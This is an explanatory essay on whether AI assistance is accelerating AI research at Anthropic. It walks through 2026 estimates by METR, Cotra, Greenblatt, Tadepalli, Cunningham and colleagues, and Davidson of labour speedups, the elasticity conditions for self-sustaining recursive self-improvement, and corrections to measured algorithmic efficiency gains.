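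Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic first sped up by adopting large-scale reinforcement learning.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from METR's result. AI assistance speeds up the search for better algorithms but not the growth of training compute, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2x to 3x faster. That search needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that figure, or 4x to 9x. Researchers also use up the easy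 ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally report 12x.

Others get lower figures. Greenblatt guesses, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that labour about five times faster would be enough to double progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the speedup below 50%, because a company with faster researchers would also give them more chips. Tadepalli uses this formula:

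software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. This difference affects how fast any takeoff on existing hardware would be, because AI can speed up its own research without new chips, but a company can't keep doubling its research compute without them.

Whether such a speedup feeds on itself is a separate question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

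a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the effect of existing algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvements, b is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and c is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. The value of a is usually well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. With made-up values of 0.4 for a, 0.8 for b and 0.5 for c, the total, a + bc, is 0.8 and progress gradually slows. If AI became more useful for research and b rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

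Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by roughly 9% since coding agents arrived. The best models gain about 14 points a year, so 9% a point would multiply research productivity by 3.3 a year, while the condition requires 7.1. By this measure the feedback was still too weak, but they think it has been getting stronger, and they made the estimate before METR published its findings on Anthropic.

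The pace of progress alone isn't enough to tell which side of the threshold a company is on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a related model to show that the feedback can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast even when the feedback isn't self-amplifying.

Improvements whose benefits depend on scale complicate the estimate, because past gains came while training runs were growing. Davidson considers how large an error this causes. Many models of automated research depend on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In the simplest of these models, progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates if r is above 1.

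In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of 3.3x. But if it had used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match that model, a gain of 2.5x. The lower figure is the right one for a period when the number of chips hardly changes.

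Davidson expects the correction to be small if companies measure their progress every few months, but it could still matter near the threshold. If research inputs grew 2.4x in the same year, r would fall from ln(3.3)/ln(2.4), about 1.4, to ln(2.5)/ln(2.4), about 1.05. The correction is much larger over long periods. The first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues reported a gain of about 21,400x, which Forethought notes shrinks to 155x if compute stays at 10^18 FLOP throughout.

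A shortage of compute for experiments could also stop the feedback. Two economists from the September paper wrote for METR (2026) that limits on experiments, data or chips might cause an acceleration to die out, but that the evidence for any of these limits isn't overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If the feedback is strong, gradual progress could close the gap quickly. Suppose efficiency improves 3x in the first year and the annual factor is squared each year, giving 9x in the second year and an annual rate of 81x in the third. A 1,000x gap would then close in 2.8 years, compared with 6.3 years at a constant 3x per year. Efficiency would rise 37x in the last ten months, even if each improvement were small.

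More efficient algorithms would also ease the shortage of compute for experiments. A company with 500,000 chips can complete about six training runs of 10^27 FLOP a year. If a run took only 10^24 FLOP, the company could complete more than 6,000.
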